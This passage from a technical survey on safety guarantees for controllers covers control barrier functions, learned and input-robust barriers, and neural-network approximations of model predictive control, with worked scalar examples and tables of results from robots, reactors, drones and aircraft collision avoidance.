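In 10 trials, a mobile robot with this barrier function avoided pedestrians who deliberately crossed its path. Its filter could violate the barrier condition at a penalty, so the quadratic programme always had a solution. The learned value fell slightly below zero, which Derajić and colleagues attribute to differences between the model and the robot. The barrier function had been trained with a few extra centimetres around the robot and the pedestrians, and this margin was enough to cover the error. Ten trials without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 26%.

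### Input-to-state safety

Suppose the barrier function is correct but the applied input is slightly wrong. If the error lowers the next value of b by at most η, then

b(next) ≥ βb − η

If b is at least −η/(1 − β) now, then by this inequality it will also be at least −η/(1 − β) at the next step. The larger set b ≥ −η/(1 − β) is therefore invariant, though the original set may not be. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety.

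Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, strengthen the continuous-time condition so that small errors do no harm at all. Let y be the size of ∇b·g, which measures how strongly the input affects b. They require

∇b·(f + gu) ≥ −ab + c₁y + c₂y²

with positive constants c₁ and c₂. An input error of size e lowers the left side by at most ye. If e is at most c₁, the extra terms cover this and the original set stays invariant. For larger e, the shortfall is greatest at y = (e − c₁)/(2c₂), and the invariant set is

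b ≥ −(e − c₁)²/(4ac₂)

With a = c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.1 and e = 0.3, b can fall to −0.01.

These results assume that the controller can satisfy the condition at every state, including states outside the original set. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that, without input limits, every barrier function that strictly satisfies the ordinary condition also allows the strengthened one. Such a function may not allow the strengthened condition when inputs are limited.

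The largest safe set of the scalar example, |x| ≤ 5, leaves no margin for input error. At x = 5, an input error of 0.05 moves the state to 5.05. From there the violation grows by 20% per step even with the largest corrective input, while the barrier condition requires it to shrink. With β = 0.5, the formula gives the larger set |x| ≤ 5.1, but this set is not invariant.

The smaller set |x| ≤ 4 does leave room for error, since holding the state at 4 takes an input of −0.8, with 0.2 to spare. With b = 4 − |x|, β = 0.5 and the same error of 0.05, the larger set is |x| ≤ 4.1. At 4.1 the controller has to aim for 4.05, which takes an input of −0.87. The error can then return the state to at most 4.1.

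Full braking at 4 leads to 3.8, so a controller that brakes this hard keeps the state within 4 for errors up to 0.2. No controller can tolerate more, since the largest robust safe set would then be smaller than |x| ≤ 4. A filter that enforces only the barrier condition tolerates less, because at the edge it needs only to hold the state in place. The larger set is invariant for errors up to

0.2(1 − β)/(1.2 − β)

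which is 0.14 for β = 0.5 and 0.07 for β = 0.9. The guarantee for the larger set therefore depends on spare control authority in the band just outside the original one.

Wabersich and colleagues create this band deliberately by computing a set that is robust to an artificial disturbance and using a slightly smaller copy as the safe set. With a disturbance of 0.1 in the scalar example, the robust set is |x| ≤ 4.5 and the safe set can be |x| ≤ 4.4, since full braking moves the state from 4.5 to 4.4 in one step. In a simulated chain of five pendulums, states that started in the band consistently returned to the safe set.

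They also train networks to approximate the barrier function when the exact one is too slow to compute. If the error is at most ε, they guarantee only that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set whose size depends on ε. This helps only if there is a band around the safe set, because the approximation can classify states just outside the set as safe. For example, if the exact function is 1 − |x|/5, the safe set is |x| ≤ 5, but an error of 0.02 is enough to include x = 5.1.

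### Barrier functions of the state and the input

The filters above need a model to predict the next state. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, avoid this by learning a function q(x, u) that rates an input directly. In one version, its exact form is

q(x, u) = min{margin at x, b(f(x, u))/β}

and the filter accepts inputs with q ≥ 0. Suppose the learned q̂ differs from q by at most ε. A good input may look worse than it is by ε, so the filter has to lower its threshold and accept inputs with

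q̂(x, u) ≥ −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β)

He and colleagues prove that the set

b ≥ −2βε/(1 − β)

is then invariant. From any state in this set, the barrier condition supplies an input with q ≥ −2βε/(1 − β). Its learned rating is lower by at most ε, which is exactly the new threshold. Conversely, any accepted input has q ≥ −2ε/(1 − β), so the next value of b is at least β times this and the state remains in the set.

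A second theorem covers barrier functions learned from an expert controller's runs. Here ε measures how far the learned functions violate their training conditions, and the set grows by 2ε/(1 − β).

| β | Growth, learned from a known barrier function | Growth, learned from an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22ε | 2.2ε |
| 0.5 | 2ε | 4ε |
| 0.9 | 18ε | 20ε |

A small β limits the growth but requires violations to shrink quickly, which takes more spare control. For b = 4 − |x| in the scalar example, the condition holds up to |x| = 4.18 with β = 0.1 and up to |x| = 4.67 with β = 0.9. With β = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the larger set is |x| ≤ 4.9. This set lies well within the physical limit of 10 and within the largest safe set, but the theorem does not apply because the barrier condition fails beyond |x| = 4.67.

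The error bound must also hold at every state and input the theorem covers. Neither theorem applies to barrier functions trained by reinforcement learning, because the equation for those functions has β = 1 and their training error may be unbounded.

### Keeping the larger set within the limits

To keep the larger set within the physical limits, He and colleagues learn the barrier function for limits tightened by at least the expected growth. This leaves room between the set and the limits but does not necessarily leave spare control authority. In the scalar example, tightening the limit from 10 to 9 does not change the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 5, because the available braking determines its edge.

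*State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, builds the spare control into the barrier function instead. It requires that from every state in the set, some input leads to b ≥ λ for a fixed λ > 0. The original set then stays invariant if the error in the learned next value is at most λ/2. The limit is half of λ because the error can both lower the estimated value of the best input and raise that of an accepted input. For |x| ≤ 4, λ is 0.2, so the filter tolerates an error of 0.1 without relying on any state outside the set.

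They tested the filters on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, starting from 551 states near the edge of the safe set. The filtered controller was a network trained to imitate MPC.

| Filter | Runs within the limits |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Original limits | 70% |
| Tightened limits | 99% |
| Spare control built in | 100% |
| Spare control built in, more general network | 97% |

The first three filters used functions that are quadratic in the input, so the problem at each step is convex. The more general network in the last row makes the problem non-convex. He et al. attribute its failures mainly to the solver, which did not always find the best input.

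The 2025 paper applies its expert-based theorem to a simulated car among obstacles. With β = 0.1 and a measured ε of 0.083, the growth is 0.184, and the paper tightens the limits by 0.2. Its formula applies this tightening to every limit, so the speed range shrinks from 0–1 to 0.2–0.8, which rules out standing still.

The evidence for ε is weaker than the theorem requires. It comes from the training samples, and any sampled test could cover only most states, not all of them. The paper also checks the conditions only on states from which the expert succeeds, but the theorem requires them to hold on the whole enlarged set, including the band where spare control matters.

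The larger test of the method used a barrier function trained by reinforcement learning, which the theorem does not cover. In 141 runs, a controller that ignored obstacles stayed within all limits 58% of the time without a filter, 79% with a filter that used a learned model, and 100% with the state-action filter. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the corresponding shares were 71%, 79% and 96%. The state-action filter took about 2 milliseconds per step. MPC with a horizon of 20 steps also stayed within the limits in every run but took 33 milliseconds per step.

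### Neural barriers inside MPPI

A barrier function can replace the terminal set in a predictive controller, because a plan that satisfies the barrier condition at every step also ends in the safe set. Yin and colleagues use a barrier function this way in MPPI. They train a network to predict the smallest margin the system will ever reach from each state under a fixed controller. If the prediction is exact, it is a barrier function, because following that controller never lowers its value.

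The training equation sets the value of a state to the smaller of its current margin and the value of the next state. A sufficiently low constant also satisfies this equation, so Yin and colleagues discount future values to exclude such solutions. The discount reduces the weight of distant violations. Suppose the fixed controller in the scalar example brakes fully from 5.1 and the run ends at 10.52, the first state beyond the limit. The true value is −0.52. With a discount factor of 0.99, the computed value is +0.34, so the state is wrongly classified as safe. With a factor of 0.999, it is −0.43, and the state is correctly classified as unsafe.

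Yin and colleagues take the smaller of the learned value and the current margin, so the resulting set contains no forbidden states. They enforce the barrier condition with a finite penalty and do not verify it. They acknowledge that the averaged plan can violate the condition even if every sample satisfies it. The method therefore does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

They also change the sampling. When a sampled path violates the barrier condition at some step, the computer replaces its state with the current state of a randomly chosen path that satisfies the condition, then continues with the original path's remaining inputs. In the scalar example, random search from 4.9 with 1,000 three-step plans had a 94% chance of finding no feasible plan. If the computer instead replaces every path that leaves |x| ≤ 5, about 60 of the 1,000 paths stay within the bounds at the first step, 36 at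 the second and 29 at the third. If no path satisfies the condition at some step, there is no state to copy, and the planner relies on the penalties alone.

On a simulated one-fifth-scale car, adding this resampling to an older MPPI variant with a hand-made barrier function cut the number of samples needed to reach the same collision rate from 190 to 40. The next comparison used 30 samples, a 15-step horizon and a target speed of 12 metres per second. A collision means touching the edge of the track, and a crash means leaving the track completely.

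| Planner | Crashes | Collisions | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with learned barrier and resampling | 4% | 6% | 74 |
| MPPI with hand-made barrier | 46% | 70% | 107 |
| Plain MPPI | 98% | 100% | 130 |
| CEM | 100% | 100% | 88 |

The improvement over the second row combines the effects of the learned barrier and the resampling. In tests at several speeds with random disturbances, almost every run with every planner touched the edge of the track, but the new method still rarely crashed. In a simulated drone flight, only the new method had no crashes at any horizon, including the shortest, 10 steps. At long horizons, the drone stayed safe but often failed to get through a narrow corridor, because the sampling error grows with the horizon.

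Yin and colleagues deliberately used a cost function that rewarded collisions when they tested the planners on the real car. The new method completed 10 laps without a collision, though the car swerved noticeably. Both other MPPI planners crashed by the first turn.

### Bounds on the exit probability

No bounded set stays invariant under Gaussian noise. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) instead requires the expected next value of the barrier function b to be at least βb and bounds the probability that the state leaves the set within K steps.

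Let σ be the product of the size of the noise and the Lipschitz constants that carry it through the system and into b. For any D > 0, the exit probability is at most

[v/(m + v)]^(m+v) eᵐ + K exp(−D²/(2σ²))

where

- m = βᴷb(x₀)/D,
- v = σ²S/D², and
- S = (1 − β²ᴷ)/(1 − β²).

The engineer can choose the D that gives the lowest bound. The exponential term accounts for single, unusually large disturbances, and the rest of the bound accounts for the gradual accumulation of smaller ones.

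The factor βᴷ weakens the bound quickly. For the paper's simulated wheeled robot, β is 0.95, σ is about 0.0013 and a time step lasts 0.02 seconds. From a state with b = 0.1, the best choice of D gives:

| Steps | Time | Bound on the exit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 s | 0.08% |
| 50 | 1 s | 36% |
| 100 | 2 s | 99% |

The simulated tasks run for up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps, which is far too long for this bound to be useful. With β = 1, the bound would be about 8% over 1,000 steps, but the controller could then never let the expected value of b fall.

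The bound applies to the physical limits only if the learned set lies within them. Kaypak and colleagues train b on sensor readings that label nearby states as safe or unsafe, which encourages this but does not guarantee it. The model is also learned, so to allow for its errors, the planned input must satisfy the barrier condition by a margin of at least the Lipschitz constant of b times the combined error in the predicted mean and spread of the next state.

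Kaypak and colleagues' planner avoids the problem with averages by using the MPPI average only as a centre for new samples. It then applies the first input of the best single plan that passes the barrier checks, which subtract an allowance for the predicted noise. With the robot's settings, this allowance requires b to rise in the predicted next state whenever it is below about 0.026, so the controller again needs spare control near the edge. If five attempts find no plan that passes, the planner drops the barrier constraint and searches for the plan that comes closest to satisfying it. The exit bound does not cover steps on which this plan violates the condition.

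## Neural networks that replace the optimiser

Controllers with a learned safe set or barrier function still have to search for an input at every time step. An engineer can avoid this search by solving the planning problem in advance for many states and training a neural network on the answers. The machine then runs only the network, which turns a state into an input with a fixed number of simple operations. This makes MPC practical on cheap processors and on machines that need a new input every millisecond. But the network does not check limits, so the engineer has to show beforehand that its errors will not make the machine violate them.

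### Networks and piecewise linear laws

For a linear system with a quadratic cost and flat-sided constraint sets, the MPC law is piecewise affine, meaning that within each piece the input is a linear function of the state plus a constant. A good controller for the scalar example (x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1) has three pieces. It applies u = −0.8x for |x| ≤ 1.25, u = −1 for x > 1.25, and u = 1 for x < −1.25.

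Explicit MPC computes all the pieces in advance and stores them in a table. Karg and Lucia point out that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints, which limits the method to small systems. A network of rectified linear units, the on–off neurons described earlier, also computes a piecewise linear function. Two such neurons reproduce the three-piece law exactly:

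u = 1 − 0.8 max(0, x + 1.25) + 0.8 max(0, x − 1.25)

Karg and Lucia prove that networks of a known size can represent any piecewise linear MPC law. The number of linear pieces a network can represent can grow exponentially with its number of layers, while its memory grows only linearly. However, they prove only that suitable weights exist. In practice the network has some error, because training may not find those weights and because the law for a nonlinear system is generally not piecewise linear.

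### A planner that tolerates wrong inputs

Hertneck and colleagues keep the guarantee despite this error in two steps:

1. Design an MPC controller that stays recursively feasible and respects the limits even if every input is wrong by up to ε.
2. Train a network on this controller, and show that its input is within ε of the planner's at every state the machine reaches.

The network's error is then a disturbance that the MPC design already tolerates. The planner never runs on the machine, so it can take seconds per state.

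The tolerance ε shrinks the safe set. Suppose ε = 0.1 in the scalar example and the program clips any output beyond ±1 to ±1. When the planner's input is −1, the machine applies −0.9 at worst, so the safe set shrinks from |x| ≤ 5 to |x| ≤ 4.5, as it does for a disturbance of 0.1. Hertneck and colleagues instead restrict the planner's inputs, here to |u| ≤ 0.9, so that the planned input plus the error is always allowed. At worst the machine then brakes with only 0.8, and the safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 4. Clipping keeps more of the safe set here, and it cannot increase the error because the planner's input already lies within the limits.

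### How an input error grows along the plan

In more than one dimension, engineers rarely know the exact robust safe set and tighten the constraints along the plan instead. Let L_x and L_u be the Lipschitz constants of the model with respect to the state and the input. Let dₙ be a bound on the distance between the planned state and the real one after n steps if every input is wrong by up to ε. Both start from the measured state, so d₀ = 0. At each step the dynamics magnify the old distance by at most L_x, and the new input error adds at most L_u ε:

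dₙ₊₁ = L_x dₙ + L_u ε

Applying this n times gives

dₙ = L_u ε (1 + L_x + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹) = L_u ε (L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1)

The last form requires L_x ≠ 1. The planner must keep its predicted state at step n at least dₙ inside the limits. With ε = 0.1, the limit of 10 in the scalar example shrinks as follows:

| Step | Possible distance from the plan | Tightened limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.90 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 9.26 |
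| 10 | 2.60 | 7.40 |
| 15 | 7.20 | 2.80 |
| 17 | 10.59 | No state left |

This tightening also preserves recursive feasibility. After one step, the real state differs from the planned one by at most L_u ε, and by step i of the shifted plan the difference is at most L_xⁱ L_u ε. The old plan left a margin of dᵢ₊₁ at that point, and the new plan needs only dᵢ. Since dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ = L_xⁱ L_u ε, the shifted plan still satisfies the tightened constraints.

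The carried-over part of the shifted plan can end as far as L_xᴺ⁻¹ L_u ε outside the terminal set, so the terminal controller must also be able to bring every such state back in one step. In the scalar example, full braking takes |x| ≤ 4 to |x| ≤ 3.8. If the terminal set is |x| ≤ 3.8, the carried-over plan can end at most 0.2 outside it, so ε can be at most 0.2/1.2ᴺ⁻¹, which is 0.096 for a horizon of 5 steps, 0.039 for 10 and 0.006 for 20.

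For 180 steps it would be about 10⁻¹⁵. Hertneck and colleagues use this horizon for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. They report that an older method with Lipschitz-based tightening would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ there, which no network could achieve.

Their own design assumes that some feedback law can steer the real state towards the planned one, so that the gap between them shrinks by a constant factor per step. In the reactor this factor is 0.996, which is close to one but still keeps the sum bounded. By their formula, the limits shrink by about 27% over the 180 steps and would never shrink by much more than 50%, however long the horizon. The design tolerates an input error of 0.0051 on an input range of width 2.

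To meet this tolerance, they trained the network on 1.6 million solved planning problems and checked it with the Hoeffding test described earlier. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC. The network reduced the average computing time from 0.71 seconds to 3 milliseconds. The original time was too long for the reactor's time step of 0.1 seconds.

### Covering the state space with training points

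A sampled test leaves some runs uncovered. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace it with an argument for every state. Write π(x) for the planner's input and π̂(x) for the network's. Suppose the network's error is at most ε₀ at every training state, and let x* be a training state near x. By the triangle inequality,

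|π(x) − π̂(x)| ≤ |π(x) − π(x*)| + |π(x*) − π̂(x*)| + |π̂(x*) − π̂(x)|

The middle term is at most ε₀. The first is at most L_MPC times the distance between x and x*, where L_MPC is the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law, and the last is at most L_net times that distance. The total is therefore at most ε if every state has a suitable training state within the coverage radius

r = (ε − ε₀)/(L_MPC + L_net)

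The three-piece law in the scalar example has a slope of at most 0.8. If the network's slope has the same bound, ε = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.02 give a radius of 0.05. Training states can then be 0.1 apart, so 90 of them cover the safe set |x| ≤ 4.5.

#### Kinks and jumps in the MPC law

The first term of the inequality requires the MPC law to change smoothly between x and x*. To ensure this, Alsmeier and colleagues assume three standard conditions from optimisation theory. The limits that the best plan touches must be independent of one another, relaxing any one of them must lower the cost, and the cost must curve upwards in every direction that these limits leave open. A state that meets these conditions has a neighbourhood in which the best plan touches the same limits and the law is smooth. The training state x* must lie both in this neighbourhood and within the radius r.

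A dense grid does not ensure this, as Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge, because the neighbourhoods can have any shape and size. The consequences depend on whether the control law has a kink or a jump between x and x*. In the scalar example, the states 1.24 and 1.26 lie on either side of a kink, where the input limit starts to apply, but the inequality still holds because the law is continuous there. It can fail at a jump, such as where a car's best plan switches from one side of an obstacle to the other, because a training state one centimetre away can require the opposite input.

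The paper's main theorem allows such irregular states if they form a set of zero volume. It also assumes a random disturbance with a continuous distribution, so the machine almost surely never lands exactly on one of them. Large jumps are still a problem, because a continuous network can stay within ε of the law on both sides of a jump only if the jump is no larger than 2ε. Where the law has a larger jump, more training data cannot help, and the engineer has to change the planner, for example by making it commit to one side of the obstacle.

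#### A reactor with four state variables

Alsmeier and colleagues test the method on a simulated reactor whose state is four concentrations, each kept between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The controller sets a feed concentration between 1.0 and 1.5. They allow an input error of 0.05, a tenth of this range. With ε₀ = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_net = 3.5, the coverage radius is 0.0060, and covering the feasible states takes 6.4 million training points.

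In tests from 100 new starting states, each run for 160 steps, the network stayed within every limit. Its largest error was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the allowed 0.05. The mean computing time fell from 20.7 to 0.59 milliseconds. The reactor's time step is half a minute, so it did not need this speed, but the network could run on a much slower processor.

The formula for dₙ, with the paper's small allowance for other disturbances, gives a tightening of about a quarter of each concentration range by the end of the ten-step horizon. This is large for an error that stayed below 0.001. A smaller ε would reduce the tightening but require more data. With ε = 0.02 and the same ε₀, the radius would be a quarter as large, and the number of training points would be 256 times as large, or about 1.6 billion.

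The number of grid points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In this example, the radius corresponds to about 67 values per concentration, or 20 million grid points, of which roughly a third are feasible. With eight state variables, 67 values per variable would give 400 trillion points, and the grid would still be too coarse because the corners of a cube lie farther from its centre in higher dimensions.

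The certificate also depends on estimates of L_MPC and the set of feasible states. L_net is a proven bound, because Alsmeier and colleagues enforce it during training by limiting the weights. They estimate L_MPC from the slope of the law at 10,000 sampled states, so the true constant would be larger if the law were steeper somewhere between the samples. The network's error at the training points was at most 0.0014 instead of 0.01, so the bound of 0.05 would hold for L_MPC up to 4.6, almost 50% above the estimate. They estimate the set of feasible states from a grid with 21 values per concentration.

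#### A drone with a long horizon

Their second example is a drone that moves only vertically, whose state is its height and speed. The allowed input error is 3, on a thrust range from −30 to 30 newtons. The Lipschitz constant L_x is only 1.05, but over the 30-step horizon the tightening removes 31% of the height range and 37% of the speed range. Alsmeier and colleagues chose this horizon as a compromise, since a longer one would look further ahead but leave a smaller range to plan in.

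The network worked well in 100 simulated runs, where the largest error was 1.35 and the drone stayed within its limits. The theorem does not guarantee this, because by the published values the example does not meet its condition on the terminal set, which contains the states with terminal cost F ≤ 100. The allowed errors can move the end of a shifted plan by 0.62, which is enough to raise F from 100 to about 240. But no terminal controller can bring even every state with F ≤ 120 back into the set in a single step, because the thrust changes the drone's speed within a step but its height only in the next step.

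### Tightening combined with a sampled test

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, use the same recursion to tighten the limits but return to random tests to check the network. Their method needs the Lipschitz constants of the model, but not the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law or a dense grid. In exchange, the guarantee covers most runs rather than all.

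Their network outputs the whole plan of five inputs for an unstable system with two state variables. They allow an error of only 0.00026, on inputs between −2 and 2, because their stability proof requires the cost of the plan to fall despite the error. The tightening is therefore slight, and it made only 95 points infeasible on a grid of starting states with a spacing of 0.01. This accuracy required 6 million solved planning problems and a network with eight hidden layers. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the network reduced the average computing time from 2.06 to 0.028 milliseconds.

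In 100,000 test runs, the network stayed within the allowed error 90.95% of the time. Yu and colleagues bound the true pass rate with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance and is therefore tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when failures are rare. With 99.999% confidence, the pass rate is at least 90.47% by this bound, compared with 90.17% by Hoeffding's. The exact rule described earlier would give about 90.6%.

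A run can fail this test without breaking a limit. The test rejects a run if any of the five planned inputs is too far off at any step, even though the machine applies only the first. The tightening also allows for errors that always push in the worst direction. In a further 500,000 runs from random feasible states, the system never broke a limit.

None of the 500,000 runs violated a constraint, so by the zero-failure rule, at most 0.0023% of starting states lead to a violation, with 99.999% confidence. This is a much stronger statement than the test supports at the same confidence, and it does not depend on the tightening or the error bound. It still depends on the simulated model, and because the closest run came within 0.000015 of a state limit, even a tiny model error could hide a violation.

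### Kernel interpolation

Kernel interpolation replaces the network with a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each sampled state, with weights that make the sum match the planner's input at every sample. Its main attraction is a formula for the error between samples. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) use the bound

|π(x) − π̂(x)| ≤ P(x) √(‖π‖² − ‖π̂‖²)

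Here P(x) depends only on where the samples are. It is zero at the samples and grows with distance from them. The norm ‖π‖ measures how complicated the MPC law is in terms of the chosen bumps.

The program ALKIA-X divides the state space into cubes and interpolates within each cube from its corners. It samples more densely, and splits regions where necessary, until the error bound is below ε everywhere. The engineer does not have to train a network, test it and start again. Evaluation is fast because it uses only the corners of one cube, but a cube has 2ⁿ corners for n state variables, and the total number of samples can also grow exponentially with n.

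For Hertneck and colleagues' reactor, the program finished in 9 hours instead of about 500. The controller it produced takes less than 50 microseconds per step instead of 3 milliseconds. The computers and software were also different, so the method accounts for only part of the gain. For a device that treats surfaces with cold plasma, the program took 66 hours and produced a controller that needs 33 megabytes of memory and 100 microseconds per step.

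The bound requires a value for ‖π‖, which no finite number of samples can provide. Tokmak and colleagues compute the norm of the interpolant on two grids, extrapolate with an exponential curve, and treat the limit as an upper bound. They call this a heuristic and say it may sometimes fail. The extrapolated limit serves the same purpose here as the sampled L_MPC in the coverage argument.

The proof also makes the more basic assumption that ‖π‖ is finite. The experiments use the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, for which a function with a kink has infinite norm. MPC laws typically have kinks wherever a limit starts or stops applying, as the three-piece law does at 1.25, so the proof does not strictly cover them. The interpolant can still be accurate near a kink, because a continuous law changes little across a small enough cube.

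Rose, Schaub and Findeisen (2024), in *Safe and High-Performance Learning of Model Predicitve Control using Kernel-Based Interpolation*, do not rely on a provably robust planner. They add samples one at a time where the interpolant and the planner differ most in control input or in the cost of the resulting run. After each addition, they simulate many runs and draw a box around the states reached at each step. They stop once the boxes lie within the limits and the loss of performance is small enough. Only states that the controller reaches need samples, which helps when the machine always starts from a small region.

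A box in n dimensions has 2n sides to fit, so the required number of runs grows only in proportion to n. For four state variables, a violation probability ε of 1% and a confidence parameter δ of one in a million, their formula gives 3,452 runs. This guarantee is also probabilistic, and it applies to a single test, whereas the procedure repeats the test after every new sample.

The methods differ mainly in what the engineer has to take on trust:

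| Method | Evidence about the error | What it must assume | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Random test runs | Starting states follow the test distribution | At least 99% of runs |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | Dense training data and Lipschitz constants | The sampled L_MPC is high enough, and the law has no large jumps | Almost surely every run |
| Yu and colleagues | Random test runs | Starting states follow the test distribution | At least 90% of runs |
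| Tokmak and colleagues | Sample spacing and the norm of the law | The norm is finite and the extrapolation high enough | Every feasible state |
| Rose and colleagues | Random test runs, checked directly against the limits | The planner tolerates small errors without a robust design | Most starting states |

All five also need an accurate model, or a known bound on its error that the planner allows for.

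### An impact wrench with a one-millisecond limit

An impact wrench tightens bolts with a rotating hammer that strikes about every 27 milliseconds. Between blows, the hammer slides back along a groove against a spring. If it hits the end of the groove, the vibration can injure the operator and wear out the tool. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) uses MPC to time the blows and keep the hammer within its 12-millimetre travel. The controller must update the motor torque every millisecond.

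Solving the planning problem on a desktop processor took 115.9 milliseconds on average and up to 326 milliseconds. A network with five layers of 50 neurons, trained on 1.5 million solutions, took 0.24 milliseconds on average. Its slowest evaluation took 1.64 milliseconds, which exceeds the 1-millisecond limit for 1,000 updates per second, but the controller did run at that rate on the tool's test microcontroller.

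Benazet and colleagues use Hertneck and colleagues' test but not their planner design. The network stayed within 2% of the planner's output throughout 97.99% of 35,000 simulated runs, which gives 99% confidence that the true rate is at least 97.1%. But the planner does not tighten its limits to allow for this 2%, and it treats the limit on the hammer's travel as a soft constraint. The test therefore certifies that the network imitates the planner closely, but does not directly measure how often the hammer reaches the end of the groove. In a simulation of 40 blows, neither the planner nor the network exceeded the limit, while a conventional speed controller exceeded it repeatedly.

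On the real tool, the speed controller ran for half a second and the network then took over for one second. The angle between hammer and spindle at impact became much steadier but settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, probably because of a remaining model error. Neither controller exceeded the hammer's limit, since the resistance was moderate. The test therefore shows that the network runs fast enough and improves the timing, but it was not a demanding test of the safety limit.

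### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an early and much-studied case of a network replacing an optimised controller. Its designers used dynamic programming, rather than MPC, to compute a score for each of five advisories (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side) at every point on a grid of encounters, and stored the scores in a table of about 2 gigabytes. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez et al., 2016) describes networks trained to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. In simulated encounters, the networks performed about as well as the table.

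The argument from a small input error does not apply to this system, because the aircraft follows the advisory with the best score. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can change the advisory from a strong left to a strong right. Julian and colleagues therefore used a training objective that helps preserve the ranking of the advisories, but it does not guarantee the correct choice everywhere.

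Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced the network verifier *Reluplex* and applied it to 45 of these networks, each with 300 neurons. They proved some required properties of single advisories and found counterexamples to others. Because these properties concern one decision at a time, they do not rule out a series of individually reasonable advisories that ends in a collision.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) later analysed whole encounters. They bounded the networks' outputs over small cells of the state space and traced every path the aircraft could take under the possible advisories. They proved that some simpler networks modelled on the same family of systems were safe, given strict limits on how the aircraft move. When they relaxed these limits, they could no longer rule out unsafe encounters.

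Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to analyse the original ACAS Xu networks, which came from an early prototype. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

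## Checking and correcting the controller's output while it runs

The methods in the previous section try to show in advance that a network's errors are small at every state the machine might reach. A controller can instead check each plan just before using it. It then has to determine only whether that plan is feasible, which it can do with a single simulation.

### Accepting the new plan or keeping the old one

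In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), Hose, Köhler and colleagues train a network to output the whole plan instead of only its first input. The controller follows the rule that made random sampling safe, with the network in place of the sampler. It stores the previous plan, shifted by one step and extended with the terminal controller's input. At each step it simulates the network's plan and adopts it only if it is feasible and its objective value is no higher than the stored plan's. Otherwise it uses the stored plan.

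The chosen plan is always either the stored plan or a proposal that passed the check. If the first stored plan is feasible, then by the shifted-plan argument all later ones are feasible too, and the machine never breaks a limit. The argument does not depend on the quality of the network, so it would hold even for a network with random weights.

The cost comparison is the condition from Scokaert and colleagues, so the machine also converges to its target. If the network never produces a usable plan, the machine follows its first plan to the end and then switches to the terminal controller. A falling cost alone does not guarantee stability, so Hose and colleagues suggest using the terminal controller once the state is inside the terminal set.

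The method was tested in simulation on a chemical reactor and on a quadcopter flying near a wall. Each test used the same model to simulate the system and to check the controller's output.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Feasible network plans at new test states | 99% | 72% |
| Safe runs with the network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs with the check | 100% | 100% |
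| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Average time per step with the check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Average time for full optimisation | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

In one quadcopter run, the network's plans were feasible for the first 0.6 seconds. After that, the network on its own flew the quadcopter into the wall, while the checked controller used its stored plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

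The reactor's controller used its stored plan almost half the time, but hardly ever for safety. The network's plan did worse on the control objective than the stored one in 99.9% of these cases and broke a state limit in only 0.2%. The stored plan often comes from an almost optimal plan one step earlier, so even a small network error can make the network's plan worse. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of rejected plans broke a state limit, which is about 6% of all steps.

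Full optimisation takes about 5,000 times as long as the check for the reactor and 7,500 times as long for the quadcopter. Part of this gap arises because the solver did not reuse earlier solutions. Even a single solver iteration took 0.7 milliseconds for the reactor and 2.4 milliseconds for the quadcopter, about ten times as long as the check, and could return an infeasible plan.

Hose and colleagues trained both networks on a planner with tightened limits, so that slightly wrong plans would still pass the check. If the tightening is too small, the controller uses its stored plan more often but remains safe.

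### What the proof still needs

The first stored plan must be feasible, as with random sampling. The network's first plan works if it passes the check, but on the quadcopter 28% of the plans at test states failed it. Hose and colleagues mention the practical alternative of running the network unchecked until one of its plans passes, though the guarantee only begins then.

The check must also finish before the next input is due. If it is late, the controller can treat the proposal as rejected, because it already has the next input from the stored plan.

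The model must also be correct, and Hose and colleagues leave model error to future work. Their algorithm never checks whether the stored plan is feasible, because the proof guarantees that it is. After a disturbance, the stored plan may lead outside the terminal set, and the algorithm would still use it.

A wrong terminal set causes the same failure without any disturbance. Suppose an engineer uses the estimate |x| ≤ 5.1 in the scalar example, with a two-step horizon and a terminal controller that brakes fully beyond 5. The network's first proposal passes the check, and every later proposal fails.

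| Step | State | Plan in use | End of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
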